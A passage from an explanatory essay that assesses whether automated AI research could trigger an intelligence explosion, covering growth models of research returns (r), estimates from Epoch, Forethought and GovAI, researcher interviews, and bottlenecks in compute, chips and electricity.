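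In November, on Noahpinion, he questioned whether the debate over an intelligence explosion matters much. He argues from the steady progress that everyone accepts, which already includes AI's rise in mathematics since 2023. Nobody calls that rise an explosion. At this rate, he thinks, machines will be superhuman in most fields within a fairly small number of years, and he doesn't find it obvious that an explosion would be more dangerous or even look different.

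Smith also thinks people can do little about an explosion if one is possible. Halving the pace of AI progress would move it from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037. Only a complete halt would prevent it, and he doesn't believe anyone could arrange one.

He also doubts that smooth progress in AI would mean smooth economic growth. Studies of electrification and computer-controlled machinery found that a technology raises productivity quickly once it becomes useful enough to adopt, but soon stops adding further gains. On this account, an economy could go through many small local singularities without a general one.

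The usual reply is that speed matters even if the end result is the same, because defences take time. Chan and colleagues argue that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture, distribute and administer a vaccine. In computer security, attack and defence could both move at the speed of AI, though organizations may be slow to apply fixes. Laws and institutions can take years to set up.

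A two-year delay can therefore be decisive. Suppose that, at the present pace, AI will make a new kind of biological attack possible in 2028, but a defence will not be ready until the end of 2029. At half the pace, by Smith's own arithmetic, the attack would not become possible until 2030, after the defence is ready.

Whether an explosion is coming also matters for safety strategy. Smith thinks that slowing down might let safety research keep up if AI improves steadily, but that an explosion would leave the research behind at once. Given this uncertainty, Zvi concludes that a plan is bad if it needs AI to advance slowly or if it fails when the crucial events do not happen in 2027.

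### Transformationalists and skeptics

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, examine the assumptions behind such disagreements. They use "transformationalists" for people who expect AI to transform society and "skeptics" for those who doubt it. Each camp has a strong and a weak form, depending on how certain its members claim to be.

| | Strong form | Weak form |
|---|---|---|
| Transformationalists | The transformation is inevitable (Vinge, Kurzweil) | It is likely, if present trends continue and superintelligence is feasible (Bostrom) |
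| Skeptics | Nobody can usefully predict technology so far ahead (the philosopher Margaret Boden) | Prediction is possible, but the transformationalists use the wrong curve (the forecaster Theodore Modis) |

Both camps have made poor forecasts from curves. The historian Henry Adams derived a law of acceleration from the growth of coal output in 1904, and later predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Modis argues that Kurzweil mistakes the middle of an S-curve for an exponential. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72%, but in the United States it has passed 90%.

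According to Fisher and Severini, the camps disagree on three questions: whether intelligence without biology is possible, how far ahead anyone can forecast technology, and whether innovations will outpace bottlenecks. Progress stagnates if bottlenecks grow faster, continues steadily if the two keep pace, and leads to a singularity if innovations grow faster. Naam and Smith expect something close to steady progress, at least for now.

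Fisher and Severini believe that none of these questions has a scientific answer. They may be right about the whole history of technology, but the third question is more tractable for AI research alone. In that case, it is close to the question of whether r, the returns to research effort, is below, equal to or above 1, which researchers can try to estimate.

### What AI researchers think

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven of the researchers worked at leading AI companies and four had previously worked at one. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits.

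Sixteen of the 25 mentioned something that could limit or redirect progress towards AI that does research by itself. Eleven raised computing power. Some saw it as an engineering challenge that companies could meet by building more, while others thought physical limits might prevent explosive growth. Field and colleagues do not say how many held each view. Five raised data, including a scientist at a leading company who said data "determines the ceiling of where self-improvement can get you".

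Fifteen participants distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones, since a machine can easily produce many ideas. Only two participants clearly rejected the possibility of recursive self-improvement.

Most of the researchers at leading companies saw a fairly clear path to automated AI research, while several academics saw major obstacles. Participants suggested that company researchers have watched earlier objections fail, but also that believers are more likely to join these companies, which need to impress investors. They said academics have a tradition of scepticism and may fear looking like cranks.

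The counts describe these 25 people and are weak evidence about AI researchers in general. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, and 14% took part. They found seven of the participants through searches for papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, eight through conference workshops, and ten through professional contacts and recommendations. Field alone identified the themes in the transcripts, so nobody checked whether a second reader would count them the same way. Claude sorted the participants by how clear they thought the path was.

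The definition may also have made agreement easier, because Field and colleagues told participants that an intelligence explosion results in exponential growth in AI capabilities. Steady exponential growth corresponds to r = 1, which is not an explosion by the stricter definitions.

In late 2023 AI Impacts ran a much larger survey, mainly about dates, of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. A year earlier, the date had been 2060. When AI Impacts asked about fully automating every occupation, the date moved to 2116, even though an occupation consists of tasks. Because the forecasts depend so heavily on wording, the dates deserve little trust. More than half of those who answered a question about the feedback loop thought there was at least an even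 chance that, once AI did nearly all research and development, technical progress would become over ten times faster within five years.

### A verdict on four obstacles

Chan and colleagues assess the obstacles one by one. The 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They ask whether automating AI research could set off an explosion through better software alone, which is a narrower question than AI Impacts asked.

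| Obstacle | Verdict | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns | Would probably not prevent an explosion | Central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research |
| Compute | Mixed evidence | An explosion looks impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody knows whether they must |
| Data | Depends on the field | AI can test changes to its own training quickly, but biology needs slower and costlier feedback from the real world |
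| Tasks that are hard to automate | Need not prevent an explosion if automation advances fast enough | A theoretical model in which AI improves both software and hardware |

The conclusion about diminishing returns has the most data behind it. If r stayed at the average of these estimates and nothing else slowed progress, each doubling of software quality would take about 76% as long as the one before. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, nine doublings would take about 17 months, and progress would then be more than ten times as fast as today.

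But the estimates of r are very uncertain. In two of the three areas, the 90% range extends below 1, where progress fades. The data also come from years in which computing power grew rapidly, so some of the gains credited to research may have come from bigger computers, which would make the estimates too high. On the other hand, most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, which would make them too low.

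There is much less evidence on tasks that resist automation. The model shows what could happen under certain assumptions, but Chan and colleagues say there are no data on which tasks will remain difficult or how much they would hold back the rest. Because the model includes better hardware, it supports the idea of an explosion driven by software alone only indirectly.

The paper concludes only that a software-driven explosion is consistent with the evidence so far, but it argues that the possibility is serious enough for governments to prepare now. Better estimates of r would require knowing how AI companies divide their research spending among human staff, computing power for experiments and computing power to run AI researchers. Only the companies have much of this information, so Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring them to report it.

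## Whether research gets harder faster than AI gets better at it

The estimates of r that Chan and colleagues collected rest on the economist Charles Jones's 1995 model of economic growth. Jones wanted to explain why rich countries kept adding researchers without growing any faster. People who study AI have since applied his model to AI software, and most numerical arguments about an intelligence explosion use some version of it.

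### The growth model

Let S stand for the level of AI software, which doubles when a new method halves the computing power needed for a given result. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate that between 2019 and 2026 better methods cut the compute needed to match GPT-2 at predicting text by a factor of 700. By this measure, S grew about 2.5-fold a year.

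Let R stand for research effort. The model is then:

growth rate of S = k × R^λ / S^β

Here k is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make progress only 41% faster, because some duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly research gets harder. If β is 1, each doubling of S halves the growth rate that the same researchers can achieve. AI researchers have already used up some easy gains, such as removing duplicated text from training data, which a company can do only once.

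Now suppose that AI does all the research and the company's stock of chips stays fixed. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the company can run twice as many AI researchers, so R is proportional to S. The growth rate is then proportional to S^λ / S^β, which is S^(λ − β). With r defined as λ/β, there are three cases:

- If r is above 1, the growth rate rises as the software improves, and progress accelerates. In the formula, S becomes infinite at a finite date, as in von Foerster's curve, though physical limits would end the process first.
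- If r is exactly 1, the growth rate stays the same, and software improves exponentially.
- If r is below 1, the growth rate falls. Software never stops improving, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

The earlier example of a company with 1,000 AI researchers fits this model. When its loop accelerated, the second halving of compute took 1.5 times as much work as the first. If the researchers never duplicate each other's work, β is about 0.58 and r is about 1.7. When the loop slowed, the second halving took 2.5 times as much work as the first, which makes r about 0.76.

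Much depends on small differences in r. Suppose, for example, that β is 1 and the first doubling of S takes six months. Each later doubling then takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the one before, which is 0.87 times as long when r is 1.2 and 1.15 times as long when r is 0.8.

| r | Second doubling | First five doublings | First ten doublings | S after one year | S after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
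| 1.2 | 5.2 months | 23 months | 35 months | 4.5 times the start | 38 times |
| 1 | 6 months | 30 months | 60 months | 4 times | 16 times |
| 0.8 | 6.9 months | 40 months | 121 months | 3.7 times | 10 times |

After ten doublings the three companies are years apart, but after one year they differ by only about 10%. Measurements of software progress are far too imprecise to detect a difference that small. One of the better estimates is that the compute a model needs to reach a fixed score falls 3.2-fold each year, with a 90% interval from 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold. A year of such data could not distinguish an explosion from a process that is fading.

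An r below 1 does not rule out a burst of very fast progress either. Suppose that software has been doubling in efficiency every six months, that automation makes research ten times faster overnight, and that r is 0.8 (with β still at 1). The pace then declines, but so gradually that the first year brings nearly five years' worth of progress at the old pace. The pace takes a little more than three years to fall back to its old level, and by then the software is 100,000 times as efficient. This would count as an intelligence explosion by Chan and colleagues' definition, but not by the stricter one.

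### Falling research productivity

Researchers can estimate r without knowing λ and β separately. If S grows at a steady rate, the ratio of R^λ to S^β must stay constant, so the two must grow equally fast. This means r equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort. It is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of research effort.

The best-known measurements of this kind come from outside AI. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and three other economists divided the rate of progress in several fields by the research effort behind it. Computer chips improved at a fairly constant rate, but only because companies kept hiring more researchers. According to Gautam Mukunda's *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* in The Korea Times, the industry now needs over 18 times the research workforce of the early 1970s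 to double the density of its chips. Bloom and his colleagues also found falling research productivity in farming and medicine. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the American think tank EIG, suggests the same trend across the whole economy: the share of inventors in the workforce more than quadrupled between 1980 and 2020, yet productivity growth lagged.

This is strong evidence that β is above zero, and Thorstad relies on it, but it does not show that r is below 1. Between 1971 and 2014, the period Bloom and colleagues studied, chip density doubled about every two years, or roughly 21 times. Research effort rose 18-fold, or just over four doublings, which makes r about 5. If denser chips had done the research themselves, in proportion to their density, Moore's law would have accelerated sharply even though researchers were becoming less productive. For the American economy as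 a whole, Bloom and colleagues put β at about 3, which makes r about a third if researchers don't duplicate each other's work. Because r varies so widely between fields, we can't infer much about AI from either number.

Economists have two main explanations for the decline, and they apply to AI differently. One is that researchers find the easy ideas first, as in Thorstad's fishing pond, and an AI system would face the same harder ideas that remain. The other is the burden of knowledge, which means that as a field grows, each new researcher has to study for longer before contributing. This may hold AI back less, because a company trains a model once and every copy starts with everything the model has learned.

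Mukunda gives a reason to expect β to rise over time. People apply intelligence first where feedback is fast and clear, so the remaining problems are ones where extra intelligence helps less. His example is theoretical physics. Paul Dirac said in 1975 that second-rate physicists had found it easy to do first-rate work in the early days of quantum mechanics, but that by then first-rate physicists struggled to do even second-rate work.

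### Estimates of r for AI research

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson compared the speed of software progress in several fields with the growth of research effort in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They concluded that feedback loops could overcome diminishing returns if AI automates AI research. Davidson and Tom Houlden made a further estimate the same year, as did Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who published theirs with Epoch AI. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Ho had already estimated r for computer chess in 2024. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli of the research organization GovAI puts the results side by side:

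| Estimate | Field | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | None given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but only the estimate for language models, the field that matters most here, has a range entirely above 1. Davidson and Houlden later built a model of an explosion in which returns fall as software approaches its limits. According to Mukunda, the model implies a roughly 60% chance that fully automated AI research would compress three years of progress into one.

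All these values reflect how well human researchers work in parallel, and AI systems may do worse. Copies of the same model are likely to have the same ideas and make the same mistakes. Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that adding agents helps a company solve many problems quickly, but that the gains on harder problems often diminish very fast and may stop altogether. If λ were half as large for AI copies as for people, an r of 1.2 would become 0.6.

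OpenAI's use of about 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem looks like a counterexample, though one success doesn't show how far 1,000 agents would have got. A company can also use more efficient software to run each AI researcher faster instead of running more of them. Speeding up a researcher doesn't lead to more duplicated work, so λ is closer to 1 for these gains.

### Efficiency and capability

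In Jones's model, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli thinks this makes no sense for AI research, because it implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better work than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He therefore divides AI research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only people can do, and derives a separate condition for each way AI can improve.

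His efficiency returns are r applied to the cost of running AI on tasks it already does. If they are below 1, the number of artificial researchers doesn't grow fast enough to make up for research getting harder. More capable models cannot fix this, because they spread the same AI labour over more tasks.

His capability returns describe how fast the remaining human work stops holding everything else back. Even with unlimited AI labour, research output in his model cannot exceed

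L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

where L is the output of the human researchers alone, α is the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ (sigma) says how well plenty of one task makes up for a shortage of another. If σ is zero, nothing makes up for a shortage, and automating 90% of the tasks allows at most a tenfold gain. This is the limit that Thorstad took from Amdahl's law. At Tadepalli's central value of 0.61, the same 90% allows a gain of up to about 370-fold, and at the top of his range, 0.83, the limit is about 760,000-fold. So a tenth of the work remaining in human hands could be a severe bottleneck or hardly any bottleneck at all. The central value comes from a model of automation in the economy at large, and nobody has measured σ well for AI research.

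To estimate how fast α is growing, Tadepalli uses the length of the tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, as measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. He fits a curve to the time that skilled people needed for 96 of METR's tasks, and assumes that AI research has the same mix of short and long tasks. On that assumption, each time the length doubles, AI takes over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. The length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of this growth to better software and the rest to more compute. He leaves out the share from compute because an explosion driven by software alone would have to happen without more compute.

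He pooled four measurements of efficiency and estimated that it grew about 2.5-fold a year. The number of staff at leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold a year. He then repeated the calculation 200,000 times, drawing each input at random from a plausible range.

| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Share of draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |

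Both returns were above 1 in 49% of the draws. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because he chose the ranges to cover the published evidence, which is poor. The capability figure is also less certain than it looks, since the median across the draws is only 2.01. He is more confident that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck, because its returns were the lower of the two in 80% of the draws. At the central estimate, a fall of about 6% in the efficiency returns would prevent an explosion.

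This is surprising, because most people who doubt an explosion point to things that AI cannot do. In Tadepalli's model, AI could keep learning to do new research tasks at today's rate, and the explosion could still fail to happen because running the models doesn't get cheaper fast enough. But the result depends on METR's tasks resembling AI research. Those tasks are well-defined problems in software and research, and real research may contain far more work that is hard to specify.

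### Whether the present loop sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues asked whether the loop that exists today, with people still in charge, is strong enough to keep accelerating if nobody adds researchers or chips. They describe its strength as the product of three numbers.

1. *The return to research.* This is the number of times that software doubles for each doubling of research effort. They set it at 1, since the efficiency of algorithms and the inputs to research have both roughly tripled each year.
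2. *The response of models to better software.* They measure a model's ability by the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI combines from many benchmarks. Each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points.
3. *The response of research to better models.* This is the gain in research effort from one more point of ECI.

The loop sustains itself if the product is above 1. Given the first two numbers, this requires each additional 4.5 points of ECI to at least double research effort, a gain of roughly 15% per point.

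Nobody has measured the third number directly, so Cunningham and colleagues worked it out from reports by Anthropic's staff. In February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet along with its first coding agent, studies did not clearly show that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In a survey for the launch of Claude Mythos Preview, another recent model, Anthropic's engineers estimated that using Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that gain comes to about 9% per point. To reach 15% per point, they would have had to become more than nine times as productive.

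Cunningham and colleagues therefore think the loop was not self-sustaining over this period. They also think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would make the loop even weaker. But 9% is an average, and they expect the gain per point to rise. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight of the 16 points, for example, the recent gain would be about 19% per point, well above the threshold.

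The threshold could easily be wrong. It assumes that efficiency triples each year, an older estimate that covers only the main stage of training. Ho has since estimated that efficiency rises tenfold a year when all stages are counted. That figure would lower the threshold to about 7% per point, and a gain of 9% would be enough. But research inputs may also be growing faster than before, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

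Even a loop that passes the threshold might not stay above it. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Cutting that process's compute to zero would double overall efficiency, but then progress would stop until someone improved the other. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts. They add that some components are already near their limits. If a piece of code uses half of a chip's theoretical speed, no AI, however capable, can make it more than twice as fast on that chip.

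Naam is much more pessimistic about the loop. He says it needs to be five to ten times stronger, whereas the figures of Cunningham and colleagues imply about 1.7 times. He thinks improving AI meets diminishing returns at every step, and that these would remain even if AI did all the research and coding.

Part of Naam's evidence is OpenAI's record of its models' work on internal research tasks. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the models succeeded without human help only 86% of the time. On tasks of roughly 15 minutes, they succeeded 80% of the time over the first seven months of 2026, and July's results were about the same. On METR's tests, Claude Mythos Preview reached an 80% success rate on three-hour tasks. Naam acknowledges that the two sets of tasks are different, but thinks the gap is too large for that to be the whole explanation.

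The lack of improvement by July is a bigger problem for Tadepalli than the 15-minute figure, because his capability returns depend only on how fast task length grows. If task length isn't growing in real research, those returns are close to zero and there can be no explosion in his model. Seven months at one company is a short record, though. As models improve, people may also give them trickier tasks of the same length, which would hide some of the progress.

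Luis Garicano of the London School of Economics and the economist Alex Imas used spending data to reach a conclusion similar to Naam's. According to Noah Smith's summary in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (2026), they found that AI progress has accelerated, but each unit of progress has cost more than the last. They also estimated an economic model of the loop and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

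That conclusion makes an explosion less likely than if ideas were getting easier to find, but hardly anyone in this dispute assumes they are. Ideas get harder to find whenever β is above zero, but an explosion is ruled out only if β is larger than λ. In the worked example with r at 1.2, each doubling of S doubles the research effort needed per unit of growth, yet progress still accelerates.

### Why the answers differ

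Much of the disagreement is about what to count as output. Eth and Davidson mostly counted savings in the compute needed to train a model. Tadepalli argues that savings in running a model matter more, because they determine how many artificial researchers a company can afford. The estimates of the rate of progress from his four sources range from about 1.1-fold to 3.2-fold a year.

The lowest estimate comes from Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older language model designs with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023, but a factor of 2,700 came from innovations whose benefit grows with the size of the training run. Without the larger runs, the gain is only about 2.6-fold. If they are right, growth in computing power has inflated other researchers' estimates of r.

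Naam is more interested in whether models become more intelligent than in whether they become more efficient, and by that standard returns look worse. A company that makes its model ten times cheaper to run gains a great deal of labour, but not necessarily the ability to solve harder problems. Cunningham and colleagues make a related distinction between narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, and broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. The loop in which AI improves AI requires only the narrow kind, so it could accelerate for some time without much effect outside AI companies.

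Even a measured acceleration leaves this question open. According to *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, but some critics replied that the company's spending on compute had grown even faster. Robin Hanson lists other interpretations in *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?* (2026), including a one-time jump and companies training their models to do well on the measures themselves.

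The choice of input matters just as much, because research effort is the denominator of r. Suppose software efficiency triples each year. OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year, and if staff is the only input, r is 1.3. The world's stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year, and if chips for experiments are the only input, r is 0.9. If the two have equal weight, r is 1.1. The same software progress therefore gives values on both sides of the line between explosion and fading. Staff numbers are also a crude measure of research, because they include people who do no research and count a new graduate the same as a researcher like Radford. Garicano and Imas avoid this by counting money, but much of the money pays for larger training runs, which are not research effort in Jones's sense.

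People also mean different things by full automation. Eth and Davidson start from the point where AI does all the research, so R rises in proportion to S. In Tadepalli's model, people always do some of the tasks, though the share they do can shrink towards zero. Cunningham and colleagues measured the loop at a stage when people still do much of the work and a better model adds only a little to total research effort.

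Cunningham and colleagues suggest a formula that shows how large this difference can be. They estimate that one more point of ECI has about the same effect as running 15% to 30% more copies of a model. Multiplying that figure by the share of the research budget spent on running AI researchers gives the gain in research effort. If the share is a tenth, a point of ECI adds only 1.5% to 3%. The threshold is 15%, so the loop is five to ten times too weak, as Naam says. If the share is 100%, a point adds 15% to 30%, and the loop is at or above the threshold, much like the estimates of r for fully automated research. Nobody has tested the formula's assumption that the percentage gain stays proportional to the budget share. If it holds, a loop far below the threshold today is compatible with an r above 1 later, and the share could change quickly if companies find that AI researchers are worth the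 money.

Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, report that AI developers publish no systematic figures on how much of their research AI does, how much compute it directs, or how much of the improvement in models comes from AI's own ideas. Tadepalli calculates that knowing exactly how fast AI efficiency is improving would remove 45% of the uncertainty about an explosion in his model, nearly twice as much as knowing everything else he had to estimate.

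Even with better records of past progress, values of r on either side of 1 would look alike for the first year, as in the worked example. Experiments could give an earlier answer. Cunningham and colleagues propose that companies randomly give some research teams more labour and others more compute, then compare what they achieve. This would be expensive with human researchers, so they suggest using AI labour instead. A cheaper substitute is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. If most said that extra researchers would barely help without extra compute, then growth in AI labour would contribute much less to the loop than the assumption that R rises with S implies.

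## Whether computing power, chips and electricity run short

A million AI researchers would still need chips to test their ideas. If they had to wait for those chips, adding more researchers would do little to speed up the improvement loop. This shortage could arise inside a company whose stock of chips stays the same, so it threatens a software-driven explosion. A separate constraint, the world's supply of new chips, memory, electricity and money, limits a hardware-driven explosion, in which AI designs better chips or helps to build more of them.

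### Substitutes and complements

Research labour and compute for experiments are substitutes if plenty of one makes up for a shortage of the other. They are complements if the scarcer one sets the limit. The elasticity σ, which Tadepalli applied to research tasks, measures the difference here too. Economists often combine two inputs in a formula that keeps σ constant:

R = (½K^((σ − 1)/σ) + ½L^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

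Here K is compute for experiments, L is research labour, and R is the research effort they produce together. The two halves weight the inputs equally. If K and L both start at 1, so does R. The table shows how R changes when a company adds AI researchers but no chips.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
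| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No ceiling |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | No ceiling |

With σ at 0.5, the formula simplifies to R = 2/(1 + 1/L), which never exceeds 2. With σ at 2, it becomes R = (½ + ½√L)², which grows without limit. Any σ below 1 puts a ceiling on R, but the ceiling is very high when σ is just below 1. Tom Davidson uses 0.83 in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* to illustrate the economists' case against an explosion. At that value, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold.

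A ceiling of 30 would end an explosion, but only after a large burst of progress. Suppose that software has been doubling in efficiency every six months, that researchers never duplicate each other's work, and that each doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate that the same effort can achieve. If research effort jumped to 30 times its old level and stayed there, software would become 30 times as efficient in about eight months, compared with two and a half years at the old pace. From then on, progress would be slower than before the jump.

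### What companies' spending reveals

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made a first estimate of σ for AI research. They started with the conditions for an endless software-driven explosion. If σ is above 1, the returns to research effort, r, must also be above 1, as in the simple model without experiments. If σ is exactly 1 and the inputs have equal weight, r must be above 2, which is higher than the central estimates for language models and computer vision. If σ is below 1, ideas would have to get easier to find as software improves. In that case human researchers could cause an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

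Their method estimates σ from how companies respond to changes in prices. A company that wants to do a given amount of research as cheaply as possible will shift towards whichever input gets cheaper, and the shift is larger when σ is higher. If wages rise 10% relative to the price of compute, a company will use about 20% more compute per employee when σ is 2, but only about 5% more when σ is 0.5.

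Whitfill and Wu collected data on wages, staff numbers, compute prices and training compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 observations, each for one company in one year. They estimated two versions of the formula. In the compute version, K is the computing power available for research. In the frontier version, K is the number of experiments a company could run at or near the scale of its largest training run, so when that run grows tenfold, each experiment needs ten times as much compute.

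The two versions give opposite results. In the compute version, σ is 2.58, so labour and compute are strong substitutes. In the frontier version, σ is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

Both versions use the same spending but different prices. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies spent a growing share of their money on it, as buyers do when a good substitute gets cheaper. But frontier experiments became more expensive relative to wages, because the largest runs grew faster than compute got cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on these experiments, which suggests that they had no good substitute for them.

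| Data | Compute version | Frontier version |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results of these checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1, so labour and compute are weak complements even in the compute version. With equal weights, that value would cap R at roughly 300, which would rule out an endless explosion but still allow a very large one.

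The data are too weak to choose between the versions. The staff numbers are as crude as those behind the estimates of r, and many of the wages come from job postings and salary websites. The largest guess is for research compute, which Whitfill and Wu set at one third of training compute for every company and every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate from Epoch AI, in which experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year and final training runs took 10%.

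An error in the assumed ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, because the method uses only changes over time, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did. Assuming a fixed ratio also keeps the number of possible frontier experiments constant in the data, so the frontier estimate could be badly wrong. The compute version is also affected, since its figures for research compute are training compute divided by three. Companies may have enlarged their training runs because bigger models worked better, regardless of the price of compute. Cunningham and colleagues, including both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

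Even a precise estimate of σ would be based on companies whose staff doubled or tripled each year, so it might not hold for a company whose research workforce grew a thousandfold in a few months.

### Whether experiments must grow with the models

The choice between the two versions depends on how large an experiment has to be to be useful. Suppose a company has as much compute for research as it puts into its largest training run. It can run one experiment if only full-sized ones are informative, or 1,000 if experiments a thousandth of that size are good enough. The frontier version allows for small experiments, but it assumes that the smallest useful one is a fixed fraction of the largest run, so useful experiments must grow as that run grows. The compute version assumes that they can stay the same size.

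Engineers already use scaling laws, formulas fitted to a series of small models, to predict how well a large model will perform. AI systems doing this research might extrapolate better than people do. If they could predict the result of a full-sized run from one a ten-thousandth the size, instead of a thousandth, a company could run ten times as many experiments on the same chips.

More labour could also go into choosing and designing experiments. If one experiment in ten now produces something useful, and better planning raised this to one in two, the same chips would yield five times as many useful results. Better planning could yield at most ten times as many, because every experiment would then be useful, though the results might also become more valuable.

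Better software can also reduce the compute that experiments need. When its efficiency doubles, a model of a given ability takes half the compute to train, so the company can run twice as many experiments on such models. The amount of AI labour doubles too. Because both inputs double, research effort doubles whatever σ is, and an explosion again depends only on r. This reply fails in the frontier version, because better methods make the largest run more powerful by the same factor as the experiments, so the gap between them never closes.

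Gundlach and colleagues found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that the largest gains came from innovations suited to large training runs, which lends some support to the frontier version. They warn that such an innovation may look modest in a small experiment. Some methods might even make small models worse and large ones better, and a team that tested only small models would discard them.

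Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example of how a shortage of compute could limit progress. Researchers usually assume that a model's capability is C = A × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. In the example, C = min(A, T) × T, so better algorithms help only when there is enough compute to exploit them. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising A from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing until the company training the model gets more chips.

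Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a more hopeful explanation. Companies may have found methods that suit large runs because they kept planning larger ones. If the supply of chips stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that work at their current scale.

AI companies could answer much of this from their own records. They know how large their experiments are and how often a method that worked best at small scale also worked best at full scale. Ho and Whitfill argue that the debate rests on shakier data than most people realize, and that new experiments are the best way to improve it. Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, writing for METR (2026), judge that the evidence for any single bottleneck, including experiments, is not overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

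Tadepalli's simulations in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* model only the compute that runs AI researchers. They leave out shortages of chips for experiments and training, so they don't help answer whether computing power, chips and electricity will run short.

### Chips, memory and electricity

Epoch AI tracks the physical supplies that AI depends on, and most of the figures below come from its collections *AI scaling* and *AI data centers*. The size of the largest known training run, xAI's Grok 4, comes from an Epoch AI summary from July 2026. Epoch AI uses the H100 chip as its unit of computing power.

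| Quantity | Recent figure | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Largest known training run | 5 × 10²⁶ operations | About 5-fold a year since 2020 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | Not given | About 2.5-fold a year since 2024 |
| Computing power of the largest data centre | Over 700,000 H100s | Doubles every 7 months |
| Electric power of the largest data centre | About 1.1 gigawatts in July 2026 | Doubles every 10 months |
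| Anthropic's spending on compute | Nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 | 4-fold a year |

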